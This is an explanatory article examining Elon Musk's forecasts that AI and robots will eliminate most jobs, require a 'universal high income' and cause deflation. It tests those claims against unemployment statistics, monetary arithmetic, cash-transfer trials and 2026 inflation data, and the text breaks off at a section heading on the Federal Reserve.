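# Elon Musk on AI unemployment, universal high income and deflation

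## The claims and the economics behind them

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and artificial intelligence (AI) company SpaceX, predicts that AI and robots will take over most paid work. He wants the government to pay everyone a high income once that happens. He also expects machines to produce so much that prices fall.

Musk has never developed these ideas in a single text, but he set out nearly all of the argument in a June 2026 conversation with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who chairs the XPrize Foundation. He said AI and robots will provide so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans". *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Musk thinks output would then outgrow the supply of money, prices would fall, and eventually nobody would need money.

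Musk proposed the payments in posts on X, the social network he controls. In April 2026 he recommended federal checks as the best answer to AI unemployment. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes him as writing that the checks would not cause inflation, because output would grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". By June 21 he had gone further and argued that the economy would need the checks. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* reports him saying that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people", since the country would be "desperately" fighting deflation.

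Musk calls the payments "universal high income", a play on universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, usually meant to cover basic needs. His version would instead support a high standard of living, but he has not said how high. Fortune (2026) noted in February that he had described little more than an unconditional payment, usually from the government, and in June the Miami Herald found neither a dollar figure nor a funding plan.

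Musk's claims depend on one another. Most households live on wages, so if machines do the work, households need some other income. Large payments to people who produce nothing would normally raise fears of inflation, but Musk replies that production will grow faster than the amount of money. The case for the payments therefore depends on both mass unemployment, which would make them necessary, and enormous output, which would keep them from causing inflation. These need not arrive together. A self-checkout till does a cashier's job without putting any more food on the shelves. If most automation were like that, people would need the payments long before output had grown enough to prevent inflation. Output could also soar while people kept their jobs, and then there would be much less reason for the payments.

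### What counts as unemployment

"Unemployment" has a narrower meaning in official statistics than in Musk's posts. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks, and could start work now. Workers awaiting recall from a layoff count even if they haven't looked for work. Each month Census Bureau staff interview about 60,000 households, asking what people did rather than whether they are unemployed. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force, meaning the employed and unemployed combined, that is unemployed. Everyone else, including students, pensioners and parents at home, is outside the labor force.

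The search test exists because lacking a job is not in itself a sign of distress. A retired teacher has no job either. But the test also removes people who want work and have given up on finding it. Take a town of 1,000 adults in which robots displace 100 workers:

| | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labor force | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 30 | 370 | 4.8% | 60% |
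| The 100 look for work | 500 | 130 | 370 | 20.6% | 50% |
| The 100 stop looking | 500 | 30 | 470 | 5.7% | 50% |

Between the second row and the third nobody has found a job, yet the unemployment rate has fallen by almost 15 points.

The Bureau publishes wider measures that capture some of this. U-5 adds the "marginally attached," people who want a job, are available, and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Iowa State University's *Why aren't citizens who have given up looking for work not included* gives the formula, which adds this group to both the unemployed and the labor force. The town's U-5 rate is (30 + 100) / (530 + 100), or 20.6 percent again. If the 100 go a year without looking, though, they drop out of U-5 as well. The broadest measure, U-6, also counts part-timers who want full-time work. In the headline rate, they count as employed because any paid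 work in the survey week is enough.

If the state paid everyone handsomely and work became optional, few people would look for a job, so the official unemployment rate could be near zero even if hardly anyone worked. The employment-population ratio, which is the share of adults with a job, is therefore a better test of Musk's forecast, although it also falls when a population ages.

### Money, output and prices

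Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices, and deflation is a fall in it. A single product can get cheaper without deflation, as televisions did for decades in countries where overall prices kept rising. When inflation slows, say from 4 percent to 2, prices are still rising, and economists call this disinflation. According to the Miami Herald, most people who expect AI to hold prices down have disinflation in mind.

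Musk's argument rests on a comparison between goods and money. The money supply is the money that the public holds; for the United States the usual measure is M2, which adds up cash, bank deposits and similar holdings. Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar goes on final goods and services. ("Final" means that the flour a baker buys does not count on top of the bread.) The equation of exchange ties these to prices:

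M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is real output, which is output adjusted for price changes. Each side equals total spending in a year, calculated from the dollars on the left and from the goods on the right. The equation holds by definition because statisticians calculate V by dividing P × Y by M. Using it to forecast requires an assumption about how its parts behave.

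A hypothetical economy makes only bread and haircuts. In a year it sells 100 loaves at $2 and 50 haircuts at $6, for a total of $500. The public holds $250, so each dollar is spent twice on average. That year is the base year, so its price level is 1.

Now suppose robots double the output of both loaves and haircuts, so Y is $1,000 at the old prices. If people still hold $250 and spend each dollar twice, total spending stays at $500 and P drops to 0.5, so a loaf costs $1 and a haircut $3. Musk expects this deflation. Suppose the state then hands out $250 of newly created money. M is now $500, P returns to 1, and households buy twice as much as before at the old prices. The claim that new money need not cause inflation is therefore arithmetically correct, but whether prices rise depends on how much money the state creates. If it had handed out $500 instead, M would be $750 and P would be 1.5,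 a 50 percent rise in prices despite doubled output.

The comparison of goods with money leaves out velocity. Suppose money stays at $500 and output at $1,000, as in the earlier example. If people expect bread to be cheaper next year and hold on to their cash, V might fall from 2 to 1.5, and prices would fall by a quarter. If they spend faster and V rises to 3, prices would rise by half.

Whether the price level falls also depends on which goods become abundant. Suppose robots bake 200 loaves but can't cut hair, and Y at the old prices is $700. If M rises to $350 and V is 2, bread at $1 and haircuts at $10 would fit the equation, since $200 + $500 = $700. Bread has halved in price and haircuts cost two-thirds more, but the price level has not changed. Deflation of the kind Musk describes would require abundance in most of what people buy, including housing, or a money supply that grew more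 slowly than output.

Falling prices also increase the real value of debts. A $100 debt is worth 50 loaves of bread when a loaf costs $2 and 100 loaves when it costs $1. A borrower whose income in dollars holds steady can manage this, but one who has just lost their wage to a robot cannot. This is one reason deflation and joblessness would be more harmful together than separately.

For small yearly changes, the equation implies that inflation is roughly money growth plus velocity growth minus output growth. If money grows by 6 percent a year and velocity stays constant, output has to grow by more than 6 percent before prices fall. Musk predicts a much larger increase in output. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* quotes his forecast of output "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this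 means at least a thousandfold increase. At 2 percent growth a year, that would take about 350 years. Reaching it in 20 years would require growth to average 41 percent a year. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long argued for UBI, accepts that the no-inflation prediction could come true but calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" (Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*).

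### Who creates dollars

Commercial banks create most of the money Americans use, so the Treasury alone does not decide how much there will be. When a bank lends $10,000, it adds that sum to the borrower's account. The deposit is new money and counts in M2, and nobody else's balance goes down. As the borrower repays the loan, the money disappears.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, influences this lending through interest rates, and it can also create money itself. When it buys a government bond from a pension fund, it credits the fund's bank with new reserves, the deposits that banks keep at the Fed. The bank then credits the pension fund with a new deposit.

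The Treasury pays its bills from an account at the Fed, which it fills with taxes and the proceeds of bond sales. Suppose it sends Ann a check for $1,000. If it raised the money by taxing Bob, his deposit falls, hers rises, and the money supply, M2, doesn't change. If Bob lent the money by buying a bond, M2 still doesn't change, though the government now owes him $1,000. M2 grows only if a bank buys the bond out of its reserves, or if the Fed later buys the bond from Bob with newly created money.

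Whether universal high income would increase the money supply depends on how the government financed it, which Musk has not specified. Payments funded by taxes would shift purchasing power from some people to others. They could still raise prices a little if the recipients spent the money faster than the taxpayers would have, because the velocity of money (V) would rise.

Replacing workers with robots would not in itself stop the money supply from growing, contrary to Rogelberg's summary of the Diamandis conversation, in which growth stops "because work is completed by robots instead of humans". Wages move existing deposits from employers to workers without creating new ones. With a robot workforce, banks could still create money by lending, and the Fed could still create it by buying bonds. The Fed adopted a 2 percent inflation target in 2012, and if prices began to fall, it would try to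 get people borrowing and spending again. Lasting deflation would therefore require a central bank that could not, or would not, keep pace with output.

### What Musk's companies stand to gain

Musk has a financial interest in the machines he makes these claims about. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, and he wants it to account for 80 percent of the company's value, Rogelberg reports. He has also said that it could bring in $10 trillion in revenue, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. The same 2025 article describes Tesla urging its shareholders to approve a $1 trillion pay package for him, which they did that November.

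So far Optimus is a cost for Tesla. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the company told investors that it had removed the Model S and Model X lines at its factory in Fremont, California, and begun construction for the robot. By October early production had started, and most of a line for a million robots a year was in place. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) gives Musk's list of what remains: the AI, the electromechanical design (above all the hands), and reliability, including ensuring that a robot does not wear out after a month. Musk expected deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. In the latest report, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (December 4, 2026), he put large-scale production at about the same time.

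SpaceX already earns a lot from AI. It took over xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026 and went public in June. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion and net income of $4.4 billion. The AI division brought in $7.56 billion, more than the satellite internet service Starlink. Part of that came from renting computing capacity to other AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, so SpaceX profits from the AI boom whether or not its customers' models replace workers.

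SpaceX's larger hopes do involve replacing human work. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for the share sale, describes Macrohard, a joint project with Tesla to build AI agents capable of "fully emulating digital workflows". SpaceX also promises investors an "age of abundance", which is close to the language Musk uses about universal high income. The company put the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026), which sets world output at nearly $111 trillion. SpaceX would take in that much only if it won every possible customer, and it warns in the prospectus that such estimates are uncertain. Still, businesses probably could not spend nearly a quarter of world output on AI without taking much of it from their payrolls.

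Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes in SpaceX after the share sale, according to the prospectus, and his fortune passed $1.1 trillion on the first day of trading. Most of it is stock in companies whose share prices depend partly on whether investors believe in the abundance he forecasts. His preferred remedy would also serve his interests, because if newly created money could pay for everyone's income, nobody would have to tax the owners of the robots. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* called the idea "the least he can do", given what he would earn once Optimus replaced human workers.

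These are reasons to check his claims against evidence from people without his financial interest, but they do not refute the claims. Musk knows more than most of his critics about what a robot costs to build. Telling the public that his product will end their jobs is also an odd way to sell it, since it invites taxes and regulation that a robot owner would rather avoid.

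## 2016 to 2024: from basic income to universal high income

Musk predicted payments for people who lose their work to machines well before Tesla had a humanoid robot to sell. On November 4, 2016, he told CNBC that there was "a pretty good chance" automation would lead to a universal basic income (UBI) or something similar. He did not present this as a worked-out plan, saying "I'm not sure what else one would do" (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*).

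According to Morris, supporters of UBI expected machines to reduce the demand for labor while producing a growing surplus, and they wanted to share some of that surplus before inequality became dangerous. Musk also saw an advantage in the free time, telling CNBC that people could do "more complex things, more interesting things".

Musk was joining an existing debate about basic income. Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, already backed the idea, and his firm was about to run a small pilot. Swiss voters had just rejected a basic income by a wide margin. Basic Income News (2016) noted that Musk had kept quiet on the subject until the interview, although he had campaigned for a carbon tax, which many UBI supporters like because the revenue could pay for a dividend to citizens. The World Economic Forum's *9 top names in tech give their view* (2017) reports that he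 expected the payments by the middle of the century, but it paraphrases him, so the date may not be his own.

By November 2023 Musk was promising more than a basic income. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, interviewed him at the end of an international summit on AI safety. "There will come a point where no job is needed," Musk said, according to ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time* (2023). He added that people could still work for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything. Sunak replied that he thought work gave people purpose. Musk compared AI to a "magic genie" that grants unlimited wishes, and said people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. The National (2023) has the fullest version of the remark, in which he calls this "somewhat of a leveller or an equaliser" because everyone would have access to the genie.

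He used the phrase again in May 2024, speaking by video link to VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. Asked teasingly whether he worried about losing his own job to AI and what he would do if it happened, he answered, "In a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job," as Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* reports. In that scenario there would be universal high income and, as Fortune (2024) quotes him, "no shortage of goods or services". He said anyone who wanted a job could have one, much like a hobby.

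In Paris, Musk used the words "benign scenario" to describe what he expects if AI turns out well, which he has never taken for granted. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, presented Musk's promise to Sunak alongside his fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The Paris remarks were therefore a conditional forecast, and a weaker claim than headlines announcing that AI "will" take every job.

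### What changed with the word "high"

An economy can fund a basic income from what it already produces. If ten people together produce $500,000 worth of goods and services a year, paying each of them $12,000 takes $120,000, or 24 percent of output. The taxes would be heavy and some of the ten would lose money, but it is possible. Paying each of them $100,000 takes $1 million, which no tax can raise because it is twice what they produce. Output would have to double first, and more than double to leave anything for new machines or public services.

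Changing "basic" to "high" turned a proposal about sharing into a forecast about production. In 2016 the payment was a safety net that a government would resort to because it had no other ideas. By 2023 it had become everyone's share in abundance, so it could exist only if the abundance did. Someone who doubts that output will multiply can still favor a basic income but has no reason to expect a universal high income.

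It is also unclear whether Musk meant money at all. He explained to Sunak that everyone would have access to the genie, which refers to AI services rather than checks. In Paris he said that "AI and the robots will provide any goods and services that you want". If machines made nearly everything for nearly nothing, people would have a high income in real terms even if they received few dollars. But a person with no wage and no savings can't buy even very cheap goods, and can't pay rent with access to AI services. In 2023 and 2024 Musk did not explain how that access would turn into money people could spend.

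These early statements already gave no amount, funding source or date for a universal high income. Without an amount, nobody can calculate how much output must grow to provide it. Kelly (2024), in *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs*, observed that Musk had not explained what a universal high income would look like, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, similarly complains that he has not explained how the system would function.

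### The OpenResearch trial

Universal high income cannot be tested directly yet, because the size of the payment is unknown and the economy it assumes does not exist. Researchers have, however, given people smaller sums without conditions and observed what they did. The largest such study in the United States, organized by the nonprofit OpenResearch, is connected to the 2016 debate through Altman. OpenAI, which he helped to found, provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto.

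*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 and were at most three times the federal poverty line. A random draw gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 got $50 a month and served as the control group. Random assignment let the researchers attribute later differences between the groups to the larger payments.

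The payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent. They were legally gifts, so recipients paid no tax on them, and they continued whether or not a person worked or answered the surveys. Ninety-seven percent of participants responded midway and 96 percent near the end. The researchers also had employers' reports to the state unemployment insurance systems and time diaries that participants kept on a phone app.

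OpenResearch's *Key Findings* gives the simple averages:

| | Paid $1,000 a month | Paid $50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Had a job at enrollment | 58% | 59% |
| Had a job at the end | 72% | 74% |
| Household income in year three, without the payments | $45,710 | $50,970 |
| Household income in year three, with the payments | $57,710 | $51,570 |

Employment rose steeply in both groups because enrollment took place during the COVID-19 slump, but it rose a little less among the people with the larger payments. The difference was 2.3 percentage points in recipients' survey answers and 6.6 in employers' records. The records omit most gig and contract work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such work. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they combine the two sources and prefer a figure of 4.1 points, about double the estimate that OpenResearch first publicized.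 With a sample of this size, the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points.

Recipients worked an average of 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Most of the drop came from people having no job at all rather than working shorter hours, possibly because low-wage employers seldom let staff choose their hours. Recipients' partners cut back by about as much as the recipients did. For each dollar of cash, the recipient earned about 16 cents less and the whole household about 28 cents less, leaving the household about 72 cents better off.

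Musk hoped in 2016 that people would use their extra time for more complex and more interesting pursuits. In the trial, leisure increased more than any other use of time. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but the researchers could not detect an increase in the number who started one, and degrees did not rise significantly. The money also did not help people hold out for better jobs. Their spells without work grew by 0.8 months, from an average of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better, and the data rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

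Younger recipients may have been an exception. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that people in their twenties worked 1.84 fewer hours a week and spent 1.08 more hours in higher education. Employment hardly changed among people in their thirties. The pattern is plausible, but Vivalt and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. They compared many subgroups, some of which would differ by chance, and the age results are not statistically significant after correcting for that.

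Most of the money went on ordinary living costs. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measured an increase in household spending of at least $300 a month, chiefly on housing, food and cars. That is less than a third of the payment, but people forget purchases when they fill in surveys. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that each extra dollar led to 38 to 50 cents of spending on everyday goods and services and 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting things. Savings and debts both rose, savings only slightly, and net worth barely changed. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the gain had faded by the second.

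Later work looked at effects on other people. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) studied the people who lived with recipients. Their combined income fell by about $1,700 a year, and partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job, though other members of the household were more likely to be in education or training. Recipients also gave more money to friends and relatives, so some of the benefit went to people outside the study.

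After the payments stopped, Vivalt and colleagues still saw lower employment among former recipients in the employers' records, but the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, sets out a follow-up covering November 2023 to March 2026, which should give a fuller answer.

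### Why other pilots seem to disagree

Many American cities and charities have run their own pilots, and some summaries of them are much more positive about the effects on work. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from an advocacy group, draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of the programs.

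The OpenResearch figures show how such a result can mislead. Among the people who got $1,000 a month, the share with a job rose 14 points, from 58 to 72 percent, but it rose 15 points in the control group, so the gain can't be credited to the cash. Pilots that recruited people during the pandemic and followed them without a control group would have recorded rising employment even if the money had discouraged work. The memo includes randomized trials, but it mixes them with weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

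A review restricted to randomized trials gives a smaller number. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that were randomized and have published employment results, the cash raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those 30 paid 500 people or more, and small trials can easily miss an effect of a few points or find one that isn't there.

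Effects can also differ between groups in ways that an average doesn't show. In Compton, California, 695 low-income households received about $500 a month for two years. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports no effect on people who had worked full-time at the start, but labor market participation fell by 13 percentage points among those who had worked part-time. Together, these trials suggest that modest payments change overall employment by a few percentage points at most, probably downward when the payments are as large as OpenResearch's, and that most people with jobs keep them.

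### Alaska's dividend

Unlike the city pilots, Alaska pays every resident. Since 1982 it has sent out a yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil wealth. People qualify after living there for 12 months, whatever their income or work. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts the payment at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for the average household, though it varies from year to year.

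Like Musk's idea, but unlike the trials, the dividend is a permanent share in a source of wealth that needs few workers. It also lets economists see what happens when a whole labor market gets cash at once. A trial can show that one waiter quits after receiving money, but not whether the restaurant then fills the post, or whether it needs another waiter because the neighbors, who have also received money, are eating out more. Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* gives this as the reason for studying Alaska.

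Researchers could not randomly assign Alaska's dividend, so Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska. They built it from survey data on other states, weighted so that the combination resembled Alaska before the dividend began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

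The researchers attribute this to two forces that roughly canceled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, but Alaskans also spent their dividends, and local businesses needed staff to serve them. Consistent with this explanation, employment held up better in businesses that sell locally, such as restaurants and hairdressers, than in those that sell goods to the rest of the world and gain little from local shoppers. This evidence is suggestive, since the researchers inferred the two forces from a model and did not observe them separately.

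This is reassuring about a small universal payment today, but it depends on businesses employing people to meet extra demand, as Alaskan restaurants did, and Musk expects that to stop. If robots cooked and served the meals, the same spending would create no jobs for people, so nothing would offset the decision of some residents to work less.

### The distance between these payments and Musk's

The most obvious difference is the size of the payments. OpenResearch's $12,000 a year is close to what most people mean by a basic income, and Alaska's dividend is a fraction of that. Extending the results to a high income would be guesswork. If each dollar reduced earnings by 16 cents, as in the trial, a payment of $100,000 would reduce a recipient's earnings by $16,000. But the ratio may not stay the same. Recipients who began with higher incomes cut back more, and Vivalt and colleagues conclude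 that as people get richer, they value free time more relative to further spending. A universal high income might therefore reduce work far more than the trial would suggest.

The payments in Texas and Illinois also had an end date, and the organizers reminded people of it repeatedly during the last year. A 30-year-old who expects to need a job again in 2023 has good reason not to leave one in 2021. A lifelong payment would remove that reason. Alaska's dividend is permanent, but $2,000 a year is too little to retire on, so no study covers a payment that is both large and permanent.

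The OpenResearch trial also differs from Musk's scenario in a more basic way. It measured how many people choose to give up work when they receive money, whereas Musk predicts that employers will no longer want them. Nearly three-quarters of both groups had jobs by the end of the trial, and the typical recipient used the money to top up a wage. A cashier replaced by a machine would depend on the same check entirely, and she may react to it differently from one who chose to leave her job to look after a child.

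The trial's 1,000 recipients were scattered over 19 counties and together received $12 million a year, too little to affect prices there. A few hundred of them could look for better apartments without pushing up anyone's rent, but if every household in Dallas had the same extra money, they would bid against one another for the same apartments. Vivalt and colleagues say that more research would be needed on the wider effects of a program at scale. Donors supplied the trial's money, as oil does in Alaska, so no one had to be taxed for it. The effects of a national program would also include the reactions of the people who paid for it.

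In Musk's scenario, one common objection to cash payments, that some recipients stop working, loses its force. Today, if 4 percent of recipients stop working, the economy produces less and the government collects less tax. If machines could do every job as cheaply as a person, they could replace that labor. But a government that began paying high incomes before such machines existed would lose workers it still needed and have less output from which to pay. Marinescu, who co-wrote the Alaska study, told Rogelberg that she agrees with Musk about where automation is heading but doubts his timeline, partly because robots are still expensive and highly specialized.

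## Late 2025 to January 2026: the warning of deflation

In a podcast interview that the Indian stockbroker Nikhil Kamath released on November 30, 2025, Musk said that AI and robots would probably cause "significant deflation." Kamath had asked about the American government's debt, a problem Musk said only AI and robots could solve. Musk expected deflation because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as machines increase output (The Singju Post, 2025). He said that prices fall when output grows faster than the money supply and rise when it grows more slowly.

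Kamath then asked why prices were still rising. Musk replied that AI had not yet raised productivity enough, while the United States was adding to its money supply with deficits of around $2 trillion a year. He was confusing borrowing with creating money, since a deficit financed by savers leaves M2 unchanged. M2 was growing by a little under 5 percent a year in late 2025, or about $1 trillion, and output would have to grow faster than that for prices to fall.

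Musk guessed that it would do so in "three years or less", or by late 2028. Kamath suggested that deflation might then bring interest rates to zero and make the debt a smaller problem, and Musk said this was most likely. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025) attributes Kamath's sentence to Musk, who had only agreed with it.

He expected work to take longer to become optional. He told Kamath this would happen in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. On this schedule, deflation would start years before people could live without wages, while most still had rent or a mortgage to pay.

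### Universal high income and social unrest

Musk discussed the subject again with Peter Diamandis and his co-host Dave Blundin in an interview released on January 6, 2026. Diamandis asked how the world could get universal high income instead of social unrest. Musk predicted both, saying that so much change would terrify people even if it made them rich. He expected office work to go first, since software can do it without moving physical objects, and thought AI could already do half or more of those jobs. He thought they would survive through inertia until companies run entirely by AI began to compete with the rest.

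Press summaries say Musk forecast that the hard part would last three to seven years. But in the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Diamandis says he is worried about "the next three to seven years". Musk answers, "The transition will be bumpy," and does not say how long it will last.

When Diamandis asked how universal high income would work, Musk said he was "open to ideas" and didn't have it all figured out. His best guess was that prices would drop. He expected governments to notice and try to create money faster, but said they "won't be able to waste the money fast enough". Later in the conversation he offered a second mechanism, saying that governments move too slowly to manage AI but can issue checks to everybody, as Washington did during the pandemic.

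Musk also advised listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement", because in 10 or 20 years "it won't matter". He made this conditional on his other predictions coming true, and it is poor advice if they don't. A 45-year-old who stops saving $500 a month will have about $183,000 less at 65, assuming a return of 4 percent a year after inflation. Saving needlessly would mean fewer vacations, but not saving could leave her poor in old age if Musk is wrong.

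Deflation would itself be a reason to save. If prices fell by 12.5 percent a year for three years, $10,000 in a bank account would buy what almost $15,000 buys today. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of adults had an emergency fund covering three months of expenses.

### How far prices would fall

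Suppose that in one year the money supply grows by 5 percent and output by 20 percent, while velocity stays the same. Total spending rises by 5 percent but has to cover 20 percent more goods, so the price level becomes 1.05 / 1.20 = 0.875 of what it was. Prices fall by 12.5 percent, and a $400 load of groceries costs $350. (The shortcut of subtracting one growth rate from the other would give 15 percent, but it works only for small changes.)

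The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Money | Velocity | Output | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | unchanged | +20% | −12.5% |
| +5% | unchanged | +3% | +1.9% |
| +5% | −10% | +20% | −21% |
| +5% | +14.3% | +20% | unchanged |
| +22.4% | unchanged | +20% | +2% |

Musk's forecast, in the first row, requires very fast economic growth, a steady velocity of money, and a central bank that lets the money supply grow far more slowly than output.

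### Whether output can grow that fast

American output has grown by about 2 percent a year since 2000. China's grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades, but China started poor and could copy technology from other countries. The closest American precedent for 20 percent is 1942, when real output rose by almost 19 percent as the country put idle workers and factories to use for the war. Prices did not fall that year. Government spending grew faster than output, and the government had to impose price controls.

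Musk told Diamandis that growth might reach "high double digit" rates. In March 2026 he forecast an economy ten times as large within ten years, according to the episode summary in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026). That would take growth of about 26 percent a year.

The argument for such rates is that a shortage of workers holds back ordinary growth. A country can build a second factory in a year or two, but it needs about 20 years to raise the people to staff it. If robots could staff factories and build more robots, the workforce could grow as fast as the factories did, and nothing in economics rules this out. Musk described the process to Diamandis as exponential improvements in AI software, chips and mechanical dexterity multiplying one another.

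The three-year deadline is much harder to defend, largely because Musk himself expects AI to replace office work before robots replace physical work. The early gains would then come in software, paperwork, design and advice. Households spend most of their money on housing, food, transport and medical care, which all depend on physical things. Tesla's robot cannot do much to lower those prices by late 2028 if outside customers first receive it around the end of 2027, as Musk now expects. He admitted to Diamandis that "manufacturing is very difficult".

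Suppose AI halves the price of a tenth of what households buy over five years, while all other prices rise by 3 percent a year. That tenth gets about 13 percent cheaper each year, which takes 1.3 percentage points off inflation. The other nine-tenths add 2.7 points, so overall prices still rise by about 1.4 percent a year. This is disinflation, and investors who are optimistic about AI have predicted something close to it. Pringle quotes Rick Rieder of the asset manager BlackRock, who wrote in August 2025 that AI could bring "disinflationary growth" by lowering unit costs and raising output.

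Lower costs also have to reach customers. A firm that halves its costs but keeps its price will sell no more than before, so its output doesn't rise and the saving becomes profit. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, asked in an August 2026 speech how much of the early surplus would go to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and other owners of scarce assets before businesses and consumers saw much of it.

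### Higher inflation in 2026

Inflation rose in the first of Musk's three years, from about 3 percent when he spoke to Kamath. The latest official 12-month figure, for September 2026, was 3.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). Prices rose another 0.4 percent in October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not calculate an annual rate for that month because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices a year earlier (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026). Analysts estimated the rate at about 4 percent (Rainey, *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing*, 2026).

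Energy was a large part of the increase, but AI contributed. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said on November 19 that "the AI buildout is exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation". He expects productivity gains to push inflation down only "in the future" and gave no date (Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The delay arises because a company building a data center competes with other buyers for copper, chips and electricity now, while anything the data center adds to the supply of goods comes later. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, partly because AI companies were buying so many of the same components, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*.

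In a 2024 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues had anticipated this. In their model, AI lowers inflation at first if households and firms don't expect the productivity gains. If they do, they spend and invest ahead of time, and inflation rises immediately. People who expect the abundance Musk predicts and act on that belief can therefore push prices up before it arrives.

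Musk might accept some of this. When Diamandis mentioned the fear that data centers would drive up consumer prices, Musk said people who worried about this were "not entirely wrong". One bad year doesn't refute a three-year forecast. But for the forecast to come true, output growth must now rise from roughly normal to faster than the growth of the money supply within about two years.

### Whether velocity stays constant

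Even if output did outgrow money, prices might not fall. In 2023, M2 shrank by about 2 percent and real output grew by about 3 percent, which by Musk's rule should have lowered prices by about 5 percent. Consumer prices instead rose by more than 3 percent. Americans were spending the large bank balances they had built up during the pandemic, so velocity, the rate at which money changes hands, rose by about 8 percent. Musk's rule leaves out velocity, though he told Kamath it was "that simple".

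Velocity can also drop abruptly, as it did between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, when it fell by about a fifth because people stayed home and spent less. The usual concern about a scenario like Musk's is that people who expect lower prices will wait to buy. People kept buying computers even though they expected next year's to be cheaper, so the effect on everyday purchases is probably small. It should be larger for houses and factories, because they are expensive and buyers can postpone them. If prices fall by 12.5 percent a year, cash gains 14.3 percent in purchasing power over the year (1 / 0.875 = 1.143). A landlord would need to expect a better return than that before building apartments.

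Velocity could therefore deepen deflation or cancel it, and nobody can predict which. The swings might average out over a decade, but Musk's forecast is for three years.

### Whether the Fed would let it happen

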